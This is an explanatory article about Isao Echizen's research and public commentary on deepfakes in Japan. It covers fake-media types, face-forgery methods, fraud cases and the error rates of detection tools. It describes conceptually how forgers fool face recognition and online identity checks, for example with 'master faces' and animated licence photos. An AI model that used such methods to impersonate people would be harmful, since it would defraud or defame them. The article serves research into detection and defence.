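# Isao Echizen's public commentary on deepfakes and generative AI in Japan

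## Who Isao Echizen is and what they mean by fake media

Isao Echizen is a computer scientist who studies how people use AI to forge faces, voices and documents, and how to detect the forgeries. They are a professor at Japan's National Institute of Informatics (NII), a public research institute in Tokyo, and have directed its Global Research Center for Synthetic Media since July 2021. Synthetic media means any image, video, sound or text that AI generates, whether or not it is meant to deceive. The narrower term "deepfake" means an image, video or voice recording that AI has made or altered and that passes for a real person. Echizen often uses the term "fake media", which includes deepfakes and some material made without AI.

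Echizen comes from Yokohama and trained in applied physics. According to the Echizen laboratory's profile page, *越前 功*, they joined Hitachi's Systems Development Laboratory in April 1997 and moved to NII as an associate professor in April 2007. They became a full professor in 2014 and have held a second professorship at the University of Tokyo since 2019. In *インフォデミック時代におけるフェイクメディア克服の最前線* (2024), a symposium talk on overcoming fake media, Echizen also lists work on digital watermarks for images, from research through to products. A digital watermark is a signal embedded in content. NII has worked on watermarking to prevent illegal copying and alteration, according to *First Practical Application of Deep Fake Video Detection Technology in Japan* (2025) by the Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST), a public funder. In recent talks, Echizen describes a different use for watermarks, which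 is to show that AI made the content.

### From films to people

In September 2019, NII's magazine, NII Today, interviewed Echizen and three colleagues about fakes. In the English edition, *Tackling Fakes* (2019), Echizen recalls research on protecting whatever appears on displays and screens, and mentions "surreptitious filming". The Japanese edition, *フェイクに挑む* (2019), specifies that the work included technology to stop people from secretly recording films. Echizen then turned to protecting people themselves, and encountered the problem of fakes in that work.

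A stranger with a camera can copy a face in the street as well as a film on a screen. Echizen pointed out that companies sell over a billion smartphones a year, most people carry a high-resolution camera, and a good picture can go online at once. Their group had already designed the PrivacyVisor, glasses that stop facial recognition from working on the wearer. It had also found a way to print a pattern on the fingertips that stops anyone from lifting a fingerprint from a photo of a peace sign but still lets the owner log in by fingerprint. Deepfakes also depend on captured images and sound, because the forger needs recordings of a real person's face or voice.

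Two remarks Echizen made in the 2019 interview explain much of what came later. They said that "seeing" has become questionable as a ground for belief, and that researchers have a duty to work out attacks before attackers do and to publicise the threat, provided the researchers also prepare a defence. Echizen has kept to this principle. In November 2023 they showed a government panel the "master face", an AI-made face that resembles several people's faces at once and so might pass a face recognition system as any of them. Echizen's group had developed the attack, and Echizen said the group's detector could spot such faces.

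A press release about a science minister's award (NII, 2025) dates the team's work to a 2016 project under Noboru Babaguchi, a specialist in media processing. At that time, research on fakes mostly concerned forged fingerprints, forged veins and printed faces for getting past authentication. Echizen says in the release that the team predicted the spread of AI-made fakes before deepfakes became a social problem. The project's 2016 start is better evidence of this than Echizen's comment, which a prizewinner made nine years later. It is also better evidence than the 2019 interview, which came after the first deepfakes, dated to 2018 in Echizen's own slides.

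### The three projects behind the commentary

Most of what Echizen says in public comes out of research that JST pays for. The largest project is CREST FakeMedia, which Echizen has led since December 2020 under CREST, JST's programme for team research. They applied in early 2020, during the first months of COVID-19, with what they call an infodemic in mind, meaning a flood of unreliable information that causes fear or confusion in society. Echizen described the project to the communications ministry's study group on information in digital space in the same month they joined the group. The minutes of that meeting, *デジタル空間における情報流通の健全性確保の在り方に関する検討会（第３回）* (2023), are the fullest record of Echizen explaining the work aloud.

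The project has three technical aims. Detection should identify whether media is fake and, if so, what kind of fake it is. "Detoxification" should make harmful media safe to watch or to train an AI on, for instance by removing noise added to mislead the AI. Decision support should help people judge what to trust. Echizen compared detoxification to turning bad bacteria into good ones, and decision support to giving society antibodies. The most ambitious form of detoxification is recovering the real picture from the fake. By 2023 the group had a version of this, the "Cyber Vaccine", which works only on pictures treated in advance. The treatment hides information about the centre of a face in the area around it, so if someone later swaps the face, a restoration model can rebuild the original from the swapped image alone.

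Echizen oversaw the whole project and worked on detection and detoxification. Babaguchi, then at Osaka University, was responsible for the generation of fakes and shared the detoxification work. Kazutoshi Sasahara of the Tokyo Institute of Technology studied how to limit manipulation and the spread of false information. Echizen (2023) gives March 2026 as the project's end date in *デジタル空間における情報流通の健全性の確保*, the slides for the same meeting.

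SYNTHETIQ X, also led by Echizen, began in December 2024 under another JST scheme, the K Program. Despite its name, it is separate from SYNTHETIQ VISION, the program that NII licenses to companies for judging whether a face video is real. In the annual report for fiscal 2024, *SYNTHETIQ X*, Echizen sets out four goals: to study how forgers generate fakes and attack with them, to defend against the spread of fakes, to prevent it, and to build a research platform from large datasets and many models. Defence deals with existing fakes, for example by locating the altered region of an image or tracing where it came from. Prevention tries to stop a forger from harvesting training data or generating the fake. The project covers images, video, audio, text and combinations of them. The report describes only four months of work, and the team had got as far as basic technical specifications.

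Echizen is a co-investigator in CREST Social AI, which started in October 2025. Sasahara leads the project, and the psychologist Tasuku Igarashi is the other collaborator. In *Symbiotic AI Interdisciplinary System*, the funder, JST, describes a plan for AI that estimates and adjusts a person's "trust readiness", apparently how prepared someone is to trust, to make society more resilient to fake news. This wording is JST's, so it isn't evidence of Echizen's own view of how an AI should handle people's trust.

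### Three types of fake media

Echizen told the panel in November 2023 that the team had divided fake media into three types when it planned CREST FakeMedia. The same three types appear in the slides for the November 2024 symposium.

The "media clone" type is as close to the real thing as possible, and includes deepfakes and other convincing output of generative AI. The "propaganda" type is media crafted to sway public opinion. The "adversarial example" type is an image with noise added to make an AI misread it, though a human viewer may notice nothing wrong.

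Echizen's example of propaganda is a photograph of people queuing during the pandemic. They are keeping their distance, but the photographer uses a telephoto lens from a particular direction, which makes them look packed together. To illustrate with made-up distances, suppose the people stand two metres apart and the photographer looks along the line. From three metres in front of the first person, the second is five metres away and looks only three fifths as tall, so viewers can easily see the gap. From sixty metres, the second person is 62 metres away and looks about 97 per cent as tall. The lens magnifies both equally, so they still look similar in size, and viewers assume they are close together.

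The photograph is unaltered, and Echizen granted that the material is real, but they still called it fake media "in the broad sense" because someone had staged it on purpose to lead public opinion. This strains Echizen's own definition a little, since the Japanese word they use for working up media (加工) normally suggests processing, and this photographer processed nothing. It also means, awkwardly, that an identical picture would not be fake media if the photographer had used a long lens only because they had no other lens with them. Software that looks for traces of AI would correctly pass both pictures as real.

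In the CREST project's fiscal 2024 report, *インフォデミックを克服するソーシャル情報基盤技術*, Echizen describes a dataset for propaganda-type media, a set of ten communication techniques and a method for detecting them. Looking for persuasion techniques seems more promising than looking for forgery, though finding a technique doesn't prove a motive.

The adversarial type again raises the question of intent, because Echizen's group uses the same technique to protect people. One of its methods, from 2021, blends a computed texture into the clothes in a photo so that software no longer detects the person wearing them. Anyone who collects the photo from social media cannot easily analyse it. SYNTHETIQ X includes similar work on blocking the automatic collection of training data. These images make an AI err, which is the definition of the type, but Echizen presents them as a defence, so the category only makes sense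 if it also requires a hostile purpose.

Okumura, a panel member who works on journalism, objected to the word "fake" at the same meeting, though not in reply to Echizen, and asked colleagues to find a better term. Donald Trump had used "fake news" against media he disliked, officials in some forty countries had copied him, and fact-checkers now mostly say "misinformation" or "disinformation". The chair, Shishido, recalled that an earlier ministry group had dropped "fake news" for this reason. Echizen was still using "fake media" a year later. The alternatives would cover most of what Echizen means, but not the third type, because an adversarial example need not misinform a person.

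### Five ways to fake a face

Echizen focused on faces for the panel because they are the easiest case to follow. He sorted the methods, all of which produce media clones, into five types.

| Method | What the forger starts from | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-face synthesis | Random noise or a written prompt | A complete face, often of someone who does not exist |
| Attribute change | A picture of a real face | The same face with, say, different hair or skin colour |
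| Expression transfer | The forger's face on video, plus a video or photo of the target | The target making the forger's expressions |
| Lip sync | Speech or text, plus a picture or video of the target | The target seeming to speak those words |
| Face swap | A video of one person, plus another person's face | The second face in place of the first |

Echizen began with whole-face synthesis, showing three fake portraits and asking which one was fake. Echizen said that even a researcher finds such faces very well made, down to single hairs and the irises, and doubted that ordinary users could tell them apart from photographs on social media.

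In 2023, Echizen worried about how little a forger now needed. General image generators had been good at depicting floods and other disasters but poor at depicting particular people. That year, extra training methods that needed few resources became available. A user could download a small set of parameters, add it to a generator such as Stable Diffusion, and create pictures of one chosen person from a prompt. Face2Face, a 2016 system for expression transfer, needed video of the target, but later systems could animate a single photo, so an impostor could use the picture on a driving licence. Face swapping also came to need only one photo. To illustrate lip sync, Echizen showed a video of Barack Obama whose mouth had been altered to match a recording from another occasion, and said the result looked natural.

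Echizen's slides of November 2024 list the same five methods. The software in them dates from 2016 to 2023, so by late 2026 the list is more useful as a guide to what a forger can change than as a guide to the tools. It also leaves out voices and text. According to the ministry's minutes, another panel member asked whether the research was only about faces. Echizen answered that faces were the first target because training cannot keep up with too wide a field, and that with enough data the approach would carry over to other media.

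### Where Echizen speaks

Echizen's public statements take several forms and vary in how much they explain. NII's magazine, NII Today, ran the 2019 interview and later an article by Echizen on infodemics and the Cyber Vaccine, in its 2023 issue on generative AI, *生成AIに挑む*. Echizen also writes journal articles for specialists, such as Echizen, Babaguchi and Sasahara (2022), in *Frontiers of Countering Fake Media*. The news page of CREST FakeMedia lists keynotes, seminars and an invited talk at the G7 interior and security ministers' meeting in Mito in December 2023. Echizen counts press coverage among the project's results too. Newspapers and broadcasters reach far more people than any of these other outlets, but they usually quote only a sentence or two from Echizen at a time.

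The ministry's minutes are the best source for Echizen's reasoning because they record Echizen speaking at length and then taking questions. The slides are less useful. For example, the caption on the slide about the queue states only that a telephoto camera can stage a crowd. In the spoken remarks, Echizen admits that the material is real and argues for calling it fake anyway.

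## The frauds and false videos Echizen warns about

Echizen's slides for the ministry panel in November 2023 listed eight incidents dated from 2019 to 2022, most in a single line. Echizen put seven of them on one slide under three headings: fraud and false identity, steering public opinion, and defamation or bullying of individuals. According to the slide's title, the threat from generative AI had been growing serious in Japan too since 2021. Only three of the seven are marked as Japanese, and one of those dates from 2020.

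In the talk, Echizen covered that whole slide in part of a sentence and moved on to the detector their group had built in response, so the headings are the main guide to what Echizen took from the Japanese cases. The slides for the November 2024 symposium repeat a shorter list of mostly overseas incidents and omit the slide with the Japanese ones.

### People who do not exist

Echizen opened a 2023 talk with three fake portraits. The trick was effective, but it didn't test whether people can spot fakes, because the slide included no real face and the minutes record no guesses. A test would have to mix real and fake faces and count the mistakes. Echizen presented doubts about the public's ability to detect fakes as a personal impression, so they are weak evidence.

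After the portraits, they showed a face-swap video from a dataset Google had released four years earlier. Echizen explained that forged video can usually be detected because flaws appear as the frames change, but that this swap was very smooth.

In 2021, according to Echizen's slide, companies in Japan misused computer-generated faces of people who do not exist in their advertising. The faces had been distributed as samples. A Yomiuri Shimbun headline from June of that year, reproduced on the slide, puts the number of websites at 90 and describes the faces as satisfied customers. The advertising harmed shoppers who believed the testimonials. Because the faces belonged to no real person, nobody could complain of being impersonated.

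Echizen also lists a 2019 case in which someone created a fictitious person on social media, hoping to manipulate a share price. His slide doesn't include the outcome. The case appears under the heading on public opinion, though it would fit just as well under fraud.

These two modest examples are closer to what happened in Japan's lower house election of February 2026 than the famous fakes of presidents are. The OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Political Videos Spread During Japanese Election* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, describes fabricated street interviews in which supposed passers-by backed a candidate. The Decoder's *Japan's lower house election becomes a testing ground for generative AI misinformation*, which summarises reporting by the Japan Times, describes a YouTube channel with nearly six million views where AI-generated grandmothers ranted about politics.

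The grandmothers, like the satisfied customers, made an opinion look as if ordinary people held it. View counts can't measure how many viewers believed the grandmothers were real or changed their vote. Some of the election fakes depicted real people. One video showed two party leaders with a communist-style red logo.

Echizen does not appear to have commented on elections in the Japanese press between 2024 and 2026. The Decoder cites a different academic, Shinichi Yamaguchi.

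### Copying a chosen person

The cheap training method that, in Echizen's view, had made it easy by November 2023 to fake a chosen person is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. An image generator contains many large grids of numbers, which its developers set during training. LoRA leaves such a grid, W, as it is, and trains two much thinner grids, B and A. Multiplying B by A gives a correction of the same size as W, so the adapted generator uses

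W + BA

in place of W. Suppose W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, or a million numbers. If B is 1,000 by 4 and A is 4 by 1,000, the two contain only 8,000 numbers between them, less than one per cent as many. Training them takes far less computing power, and the result is a small file that is easy to share.

Someone still has to collect pictures of the target and train the file, but only once, no matter how many people download it. Echizen called this a major problem because it greatly expanded what people could produce with a prompt alone. Echizen gave the panel no figures for how many such files existed or how many people they depicted, so the argument was about what the files made possible, with little evidence yet of harm.

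Both sets of slides mention a real-time impersonation of Elon Musk on a Zoom call in 2020, and the 2023 slides list it under fraud. Echizen told the panel that the clip was a technical demonstration made from a single photo of Musk, not an actual incident, so people who read only the slides could mistake it for a real fraud.

Echizen's warning about eKYC, the online identity checks banks use when a customer opens an account on their phone, also concerns animated photos. The customer typically photographs an identity document and then shows their face to the camera, and software compares the two. An impostor using someone else's licence should fail because the faces differ. But if the impostor replaces their own face with an animated version of the licence photo, the moving face will resemble the one on the document.

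Echizen said in 2023 that this threat was beginning to materialise, but named no bank, victim or case. According to the slides, a Japanese company bought a licence for the group's detector in 2022 to protect eKYC. The purchase shows that at least one business was willing to pay to reduce the risk, but it is weaker evidence than a documented theft.

As an example of voice fraud, Echizen cited a 2019 theft in which criminals used a fake voice to impersonate a company executive. They obtained money from a business whose staff trusted the familiar voice. Echizen did not name the company or give the sum, and told the panel only that such cases had been occurring abroad since about 2019. He presented the case as proof that AI could now learn a person's voice as well as their face.

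JStories' *As deepfake scams spread, a Japanese institute builds detectors to catch them* (2026) describes a much larger fraud. In early 2024, a finance worker at the engineering firm Arup sent criminals $25 million after a video call in which AI had generated every colleague, including the chief financial officer. The criminals combined an executive's voice with a false face in a live meeting, which Echizen listed as separate examples. His November 2024 slides still include the 2019 theft and the Musk demonstration but omit Arup.

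Tsukagoshi (2026), in *｢約38億円｣音声フェイク詐欺で騙し取られた企業も…津田健次郎のTikTok提訴で浮かび上がる､AI時代の｢声の脅威｣*, mentions a company that lost about 3.8 billion yen to voice fraud. At 150 yen to the dollar, Arup's $25 million comes to 3.75 billion yen, so this may well be the same theft, and adding the two figures could count it twice.

National totals are no more reliable. JStories cites a Deloitte estimate that generative AI fraud cost the United States $12.3 billion in 2023 and will cost $40 billion by 2027. The FBI, which began counting AI-related complaints as a separate category in its 2025 report, logged losses of roughly $900 million. Victims do not report every fraud, and those who do may not know that AI was involved, but the gap is wide enough to leave the true scale very uncertain.

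Kashiwamura (2025), in *AIビデオ通話分析が明らかにする「ニセ警察詐欺」の心理操作構造*, cites Japanese police statistics to the end of March 2025 showing losses of 17.17 billion yen to people posing as police and similar officials. That was a little over 60 per cent of all losses from "special fraud", the police category for phone scams and related schemes.

Some of these criminals use video calls. They tell the victim that a bank account has been used in a crime, threaten arrest, and show forged identity cards and warrants. A stranger can play the officer without a deepfake, because the victim has never met the officer and has no real face to compare with the one on the screen. The 17.17 billion yen figure therefore measures impersonation and does not show how much AI contributed. Echizen's two talks mention neither fake police calls nor the investment scams that use celebrities' faces.

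The tools have become easier to use. JStories attributes to NII the statement that a convincing voice clone needs only a few seconds of audio. J-CAST News (2026), in *AIニセ動画が横行、たけしさんの「なりすまし人生相談」も拡散*, reports that a television programme about fake videos on 15 November 2026 said a lifelike video requires one photo and ten seconds of speech. Fake videos had shown the programme's host, the comedian and film director Takeshi Kitano, giving advice on life's problems, and strangers were offering thanks for the advice.

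The same programme covered the spread of impersonation by North Korean IT workers. Eleven countries, including Japan and the United States, issued a warning about it in July 2026. In 2023, Echizen had named cheating in online job interviews as a risk. In its April 2025 announcement of the science minister's award, NII wrote that criminal organisations' use of fake media for fraud and opinion manipulation had become a real threat. Echizen does not seem to have personally commented to the press on fraud by fake video between 2024 and 2026.

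Japanese courts have so far added little. The voice actor Kenjiro Tsuda asked the Tokyo District Court to order the removal of TikTok videos that imitated Tsuda's voice. Mimura (2026), in *声優・俳優 津田健次郎さんのAI製音声 模倣 TikTok動画、削除請求を東京地裁が棄却*, explains that the court dismissed the request because the account had already disappeared. The judges did not rule that imitating a voice with AI is lawful. The case concerned imitation, and there was no suggestion that anyone had used the voice to steal money, so it can't confirm Echizen's warning about fraud.

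### A smile and a surrender

Echizen's Japanese example of political fakery is a very small alteration. In 2021, someone used AI to change the expression of Katsunobu Kato, then chief cabinet secretary and the government's main spokesperson, to a smile in footage of a press conference just after an earthquake. The Yomiuri headline on the slide calls the change malicious, and Echizen lists it as an example of steering public opinion.

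The forger made the spokesperson look callous by adding a smile to a report on an earthquake, without changing the words. A fact-checker who compared the speech with a transcript would find nothing wrong, but the original footage would expose the change at once, and plenty of footage exists of a senior minister's press conference. The damage depends on how many people see the smile and never see the correction. Echizen's slide has no figures on how many people saw the fake or missed the correction.

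A far more ambitious false video showed Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, calling for surrender to Russia during the invasion. Echizen dates its spread to 17 March 2022. If Ukrainians had believed it, some might have stopped fighting, though Echizen mentions no one who did. In the talk, Echizen refers to the video in only one clause, as another familiar case. It mattered to Echizen partly as a test of their own software, which classified it as fake.

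Zelensky could deny the message himself, and Kato's real expression was on film. An invented picture of a flood is harder to rebut because it has no original, so someone has to establish what the place really looks like. Echizen's 2024 slides also link to a France 24 article about AI-generated images in the Israel-Hamas war, where viewers faced a similar difficulty.

The Noto earthquake struck on 1 January 2024, five weeks after Echizen's presentation and while they were still on the panel. It would have been an obvious example for the symposium that November, but the slides do not mention it. According to JStories, NII extended its detector in June 2026 from faces to false images of floods, fires and collapsed buildings.

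### Sexual deepfakes and an American mother

One of the two entries under Echizen's third heading, defamation and bullying, is the 2020 arrests in Japan over deepfake videos that put people's faces into pornography. The slide gives no names, numbers or outcome, and Echizen did not discuss the arrests aloud.

The other entry is from the United States. Citing a March 2021 BBC report, Echizen writes that a mother was arrested after making fake videos of her daughter's rivals and sending them to the girls' coach. He draws explicit lessons from only a few incidents on the slide. The lesson here is that anyone could soon be able to make fake media.

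The example does not support the lesson. The BBC was reporting an arrest, and in May 2021 the Washington Post reported that prosecutors admitted they could not prove the videos were fake. Echizen was still presenting the accusation as fact two and a half years later. If the videos were genuine, the case illustrates a different danger, that people will believe a claim of fakery without evidence. Echizen dropped the whole slide in 2024 without giving a reason.

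Much better evidence for the lesson now comes from Japanese schools. The National Police Agency found that cases of sexual deepfakes targeting children more than doubled in the first half of 2026, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Child sexual deepfakes more than double in Japan in 1st half* (2026), a Jiji Press report. Agency figures in Akiyama's *「好きな子をAV女優に」30万人が使った生成AIサービスから、エロと技術と、最後は愛の話まで* (2026) show that police handled 123 cases between January and June, compared with 60 in the same months of 2025 and 114 in all of that year.

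The figures count cases that police handled after a report or a request for help, not arrests. More victims coming forward could explain part of the rise. Children who never told anyone are missing from the count. Akiyama also notes that police confirmed the use of generative AI or image-editing apps in only some of the 123 cases, whereas the Jiji report describes the images as AI-generated without that qualification.

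Seventy-nine of the victims were at junior high school, 38 at high school and three at elementary school. In 83 cases, about two thirds, the person responsible was a classmate or another pupil at the same school. Seven victims had met the person on social media.

Echizen's use of the word "bullying" in 2023 fits these figures well, although Echizen has not been quoted on them and the 2024 slides do not mention sexual deepfakes. Echizen's older fear of strangers with cameras fits less well, since only four of the 123 cases involved a stranger who had secretly photographed or filmed the child, for example in the street.

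## What Echizen says detection software can and cannot do

Echizen told the ministry panel in November 2023 that software can tell real faces from fake ones fairly accurately but will always make some errors. By then the group had been building such software for five years. It had published three detectors in 2018 and 2019 and turned the research into a product that companies can license.

### Three detectors

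The first detector, MesoNet, was a response to the face-swapping program that gave deepfakes their name. That program trains one encoder, which reduces a picture of a face from 12,288 numbers to 1,024. It also trains a separate decoder for each person, which redraws that person's face from the 1,024 numbers. To put B's face on A's body, the forger encodes A's face and decodes it with B's decoder. The new face keeps A's expression and lighting, but 1,024 numbers can't hold much fine detail, so it often looks slightly blurred.

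In *MesoNet*, Afchar, Nozick and colleagues (2018) designed a network to detect flaws of about that size. Video compression destroys finer traces such as pixel noise, and people are poor at judging a face as a whole, so the team chose a scale in between. The network has four layers of filters and a small classifier, with only 27,977 adjustable numbers in total. No collection of deepfakes existed, so the team downloaded 175 forged videos. Echizen remembers gathering and labelling the data by hand. Two versions of the network classified 89 and 92 per cent of single frames correctly, and averaging the scores across each video raised those figures to 97 and 98 per cent.

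Echizen told the panel that MesoNet seems to judge by flaws around the eyes and mouth. The team's own analysis suggests a slightly different cue, missing detail. The parts of the network that push towards "real" respond to sharp eyes, noses and mouths, and the parts that push towards "fake" respond to a detailed background around a smooth face. A generator that draws crisp eyes would therefore remove much of the evidence.

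Echizen also said the group was the first in the world to use AI to detect both face swaps and expression transfer. Afchar and colleagues knew of no other method dedicated to deepfake face swaps. For expression transfer, however, they cite better scores that another team had already published, so that part of the claim looks doubtful.

The second detector uses what Echizen called several "expert eyes". Nguyen, Yamagishi and Echizen (2018), in *Capsule-Forensics*, first pass a face through part of a network trained for general image recognition, which turns it into a set of features. Three small networks, called capsules, then examine the features separately. Each capsule produces one list of numbers, û, for the verdict "real" and another for "fake". The program combines the capsules' lists into an overall list, v, for each verdict, and updates the weight b that links a capsule to a verdict:

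b ← b + û · v

The product û · v is large when the two lists point in the same direction, so a capsule whose output for a verdict is similar to the others' has more influence on that verdict in the next round. The team used two rounds.

Echizen said the aim was to cope better with new kinds of fake, because one capsule may detect what another misses. That is plausible, but the 2018 paper doesn't test it. Nguyen and colleagues report good results on four kinds of forgery, but no trial on a kind missing from the training data.

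The third detector also marks the altered area, whose outline can reveal the forger's method. The early Deepfake program left a rectangle, another face-swapping program left a polygon, and Face2Face, the 2016 expression-transfer system, left a smooth mask over most of the skin. Nguyen, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-task Learning For Detecting and Segmenting Manipulated Facial Images and Videos*, trained one network to simultaneously classify the face, draw the mask and reconstruct the original input, so that each task would help the others. On Face2Face videos like those in its training data, the network classified 93 per cent of images correctly and got about 90 per cent of the mask's pixels right. On face swaps, which were not in its training data, its classifications were close to chance. Further training on a small number of face swaps helped a good deal.

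### What the 2023 error rates mean

A detector gives each image a score, and its operator chooses the score above which an image counts as fake. Lowering this threshold catches more fakes but flags more real images. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the share of fakes missed equals the share of real images flagged.

Echizen's slides for the 2023 meeting give four such rates after describing the capsule method. The last two columns below apply each rate to a hypothetical batch of 10,000 images, 100 of them fake.

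| Test | Equal error rate | Fakes caught, of 100 | Real images flagged, of 9,900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face swap | 1.42% | 99 | 141 |
| Face2Face, uncompressed | 0.67% | 99 | 66 |
| Face2Face, light compression | 2.67% | 97 | 264 |
| Face2Face, strong compression | 17.0% | 83 | 1,683 |

In the face-swap row, the detector flags 240 images, and most of them are real. Real images outnumber fakes by 99 to one, so wrongly flagging even a small share of them produces more false flags than correct ones. With strong compression, fewer than one flag in twenty is correct. A bank that checks a few hundred applicants a day could have staff review every flagged image, but a social media platform with millions of uploads could not.

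These rates describe research models from 2018 and 2019, and the tests were small. The Face2Face test used 1,500 real frames and 1,500 forged ones, probably ten from each of 150 real videos and 150 forged ones. If so, an error rate of 0.67 per cent could mean that the model misclassified just one real video and one forged one.

The last row matters most for social media, because platforms usually compress videos again after upload. Compression saves space by discarding fine variations that viewers barely notice, and much of the evidence of forgery lies in those variations. It also softens real faces, which can make a detector that relies on blur more likely to label them as fake. To get cleaner evidence, Afchar and colleagues tried using only the frames that a compressed video stores whole, but their scores were about three percentage points lower than when they averaged over more frames.

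JST writes that the group's technology works with "a certain degree of reliability" on compressed or low-resolution media. This phrase is vague and could describe an error rate of 17 per cent, though later versions of the technology may well have a lower one.

### From research to a licensed product

The product SYNTHETIQ VISION dates from September 2021. A company's own software sends a video to a server, which queues it, analyses the faces and stores the result. The company then downloads a copy of the video with a green frame around each face classified as real and a red frame around each face classified as fake. The company can also retrieve a numerical score.

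In NII Today's *The Challenge to Generative AI* (2023), Echizen explains why the researchers built the whole service, including user registration, instead of leaving that work to a company. They thought nobody would use the core technology otherwise, and few companies had the training data and computing power to develop their own. Echizen also wanted Japan to have a domestic detector, since a foreign supplier could withdraw its service or cut back its functions.

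The advertising company CyberAgent licensed the software in 2022, and NII announced this in January 2023 as the first practical use of such technology in Japan. CyberAgent makes official computer-generated doubles of celebrities for advertising and events, and wanted to detect unauthorised deepfakes of the same people. Most enquiries, however, concerned online identity checks. In May 2023 NII began recruiting partner companies to sell licences, because a university-style laboratory could not handle the demand alone.

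SYNTHETIQ VISION correctly classified the Zelensky surrender video as fake, but that one result doesn't show how often it mistakes genuine videos for fakes. A useful test would include genuine speeches by Zelensky, compressed in the same way. Neither Echizen's slides nor JST's account of the product gives an error rate for the product itself.

A verdict is also hard to explain to the person who receives it. In the same issue of NII Today, Junichi Yamagishi, the centre's deputy director and a co-author of all three detectors, says that software can highlight the parts of a face that influenced the network. These were around the eyes, mouth and nose in one picture, but might be the chin in another. He warns that these areas won't necessarily mean anything to a human viewer. That would be a problem for two of the customers Echizen has in mind, news organisations and the police, who may have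 to justify a decision to others.

### Recovering the original face

Companies told Echizen's group that they needed to know both whether something was fake and how it was made. The group responded with Cyber Vaccine, the treatment that lets a model recover the original face after a swap. NII Today shows the same swap on a treated and an untreated picture, and the model recovers the face only from the treated one. The restored face is much easier to understand than a red frame because it shows whose face the forger replaced.

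The method requires the picture to be treated in advance, and the information hidden around the face must survive. Cropping tightly around the face would presumably remove most of that information. In the CREST report for fiscal 2024, Echizen writes that the group can now restore the original with high accuracy after a swap, but he does not say how much cropping or compression the method tolerates.

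Cyber Vaccine seems best suited to organisations that control their own footage, such as a broadcaster or a government press office. It would do little for a schoolchild whose classmates already have dozens of untreated photos.

### New generators and unrealistic data

Detectors need regular retraining because new generators leave different traces. Echizen told the panel that the group keeps training SYNTHETIQ VISION on updated data, but that doing so without losing accuracy on older fakes is difficult and slow. Accuracy can fall because training on new fakes changes the same numbers the detector uses to recognise old ones. Echizen doubted that any detector could reliably keep up with a very wide range of generators. The group has since published research on how to choose the data for continuous training.

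Echizen also said that many videos in research datasets resemble television programmes, with one well-lit person in front of an unchanging background, whereas smartphone users film in all sorts of light and often from an angle. He said researchers can become rather insular and focus on coming first on the datasets they already have.

The group's later work supports both complaints. In *Exploring Self-Supervised Vision Transformers for Deepfake Detection* (2024), Nguyen, Yamagishi and Echizen tested vision transformers, networks that divide a picture into patches and learn how the patches relate. The best detector used DINOv2, a transformer that had already learned general visual features from 142 million unlabelled images. They retrained the last 11 of its 24 blocks on real and fake faces.

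Its equal error rate was 5.63 per cent on the kinds of fake in its training data, and 27.61 per cent on images made or altered by diffusion models, the type of generator behind Stable Diffusion. The training data contained no diffusion images, but the researchers used some to reset the threshold. In the hypothetical batch of 10,000, a detector with an error rate of 27.61 per cent would catch 72 fakes and wrongly flag about 2,730 real images.

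Echizen omits the diffusion test from his fiscal 2024 summary report to the operators of the supercomputer used in the work. He reports 96 per cent accuracy and a 4 per cent equal error rate for DINOv2, against 93 and 7 per cent for EVA-CLIP. He describes EVA-CLIP as a conventional network, but the group's own paper lists it as a transformer, so this comparison can't show that transformers outperform conventional networks. In a fairer comparison in the paper, the researchers retrained only the last block of each network, and DINOv2 had an error rate of 11.32 per cent, against 15.05 per cent for a conventional network.

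A year later the group investigated why detectors fail on unfamiliar data. It trained a conventional network on one collection of deepfakes and tested it on another, from Google. Accuracy fell from 95.2 to 52.3 per cent, according to Echizen's report for fiscal 2025. The network had learned shortcuts, such as the way each collection's files were compressed, instead of real signs of forgery. The result came from a test model, not SYNTHETIQ VISION, but it is the clearest evidence for what Echizen had told the panel two years earlier.

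*File Size as a Potential Dataset Bias in Audio-Visual Deepfake Data* (2026), by another team, reports a similar problem in a large dataset from a detection contest, where a video's file size was strongly linked to whether it was real or fake. A detector could therefore score well by exploiting differences in how the files were prepared, and fail on videos prepared differently.

Echizen's group also found that shortcuts can produce racial bias. If a collection contains more faces of one race and a detector relies on traces of that collection, race indirectly affects its verdicts. The report doesn't give the size of this effect, but independent tests of other detectors suggest that such gaps are usually modest. *BabelFake* (2026), a multilingual test of detectors that analyse picture and sound together, measures how often a detector rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random real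 video. Guessing would score 50 and perfect ranking 100. Most gaps between groups were below 4 points. The largest was for SpeechForensics, which scored 81.1 on white speakers, misranking almost one pair in five, and 74.7 on others.

The choice of generator makes a much bigger difference, at least for voices. *Cloned Voices, Real Consequences* (2026) tested a detector on fake Brazilian political speech. The share of fakes it caught varied by 51.8 percentage points depending on which program had produced the voice. Background noise made the detector miss 22.2 per cent of the fakes it had previously caught, while the gap in error rates between men and women was only 2.9 points. These results make it hard to trust any single accuracy figure that comes without a list of the generators tested, although they do not measure SYNTHETIQ VISION, which judges faces.

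Deliberate attacks are also a problem for detection software. In fiscal 2025, Echizen's group used Stable Diffusion to create forged pictures that looked good to viewers but that several existing forgery detectors largely failed to mark correctly.

### Text and combined evidence

The group's newest detector in use, SYNTHETIQ TEXT, judges whether AI wrote each sentence of a document. The group supplied it for the Physical Society of Japan in March 2026. Echizen reports that a small model matched the accuracy of larger ones and ran much faster, but he gives no error rate. As with the face detectors, even a low error rate could put many authors under suspicion if most of them write their own sentences.

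Fujitsu and NII are leading a larger project that combines detection with other evidence. Inquirer Technology's *Japan advances technologies to combat disinformation* (2025) reports that a group of nine companies and academic institutions planned to put a system into practical use by the end of March 2026. NII's role is to identify false information and estimate which parts of an item were altered and how. The Institute of Science Tokyo measures how false information spreads and affects society, and Fujitsu is developing a specialised language model.

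Echizen said the project includes experts in cognitive science and experimental psychology as well as computer scientists. Their expertise is useful because some people who are told that a video is fake may reject the verdict and believe the video more strongly, and a more accurate detector wouldn't change their minds. It is unclear whether the partners met their March 2026 target.

Echizen's fiscal 2024 report on SYNTHETIQ X gives no detection results.

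### Watermarks and provenance labels

Because detectors will always lag behind new generators, Echizen expressed hope to the panel for digital watermarks that AI companies embed in their systems' output so that they can't be separated from it. A program could then read the mark instead of searching for accidental traces. Echizen gave no figures on how well such marks survive compression or editing. The idea also works only if whoever runs the generator cooperates, and a forger running Stable Diffusion on their own computer can leave the mark out.

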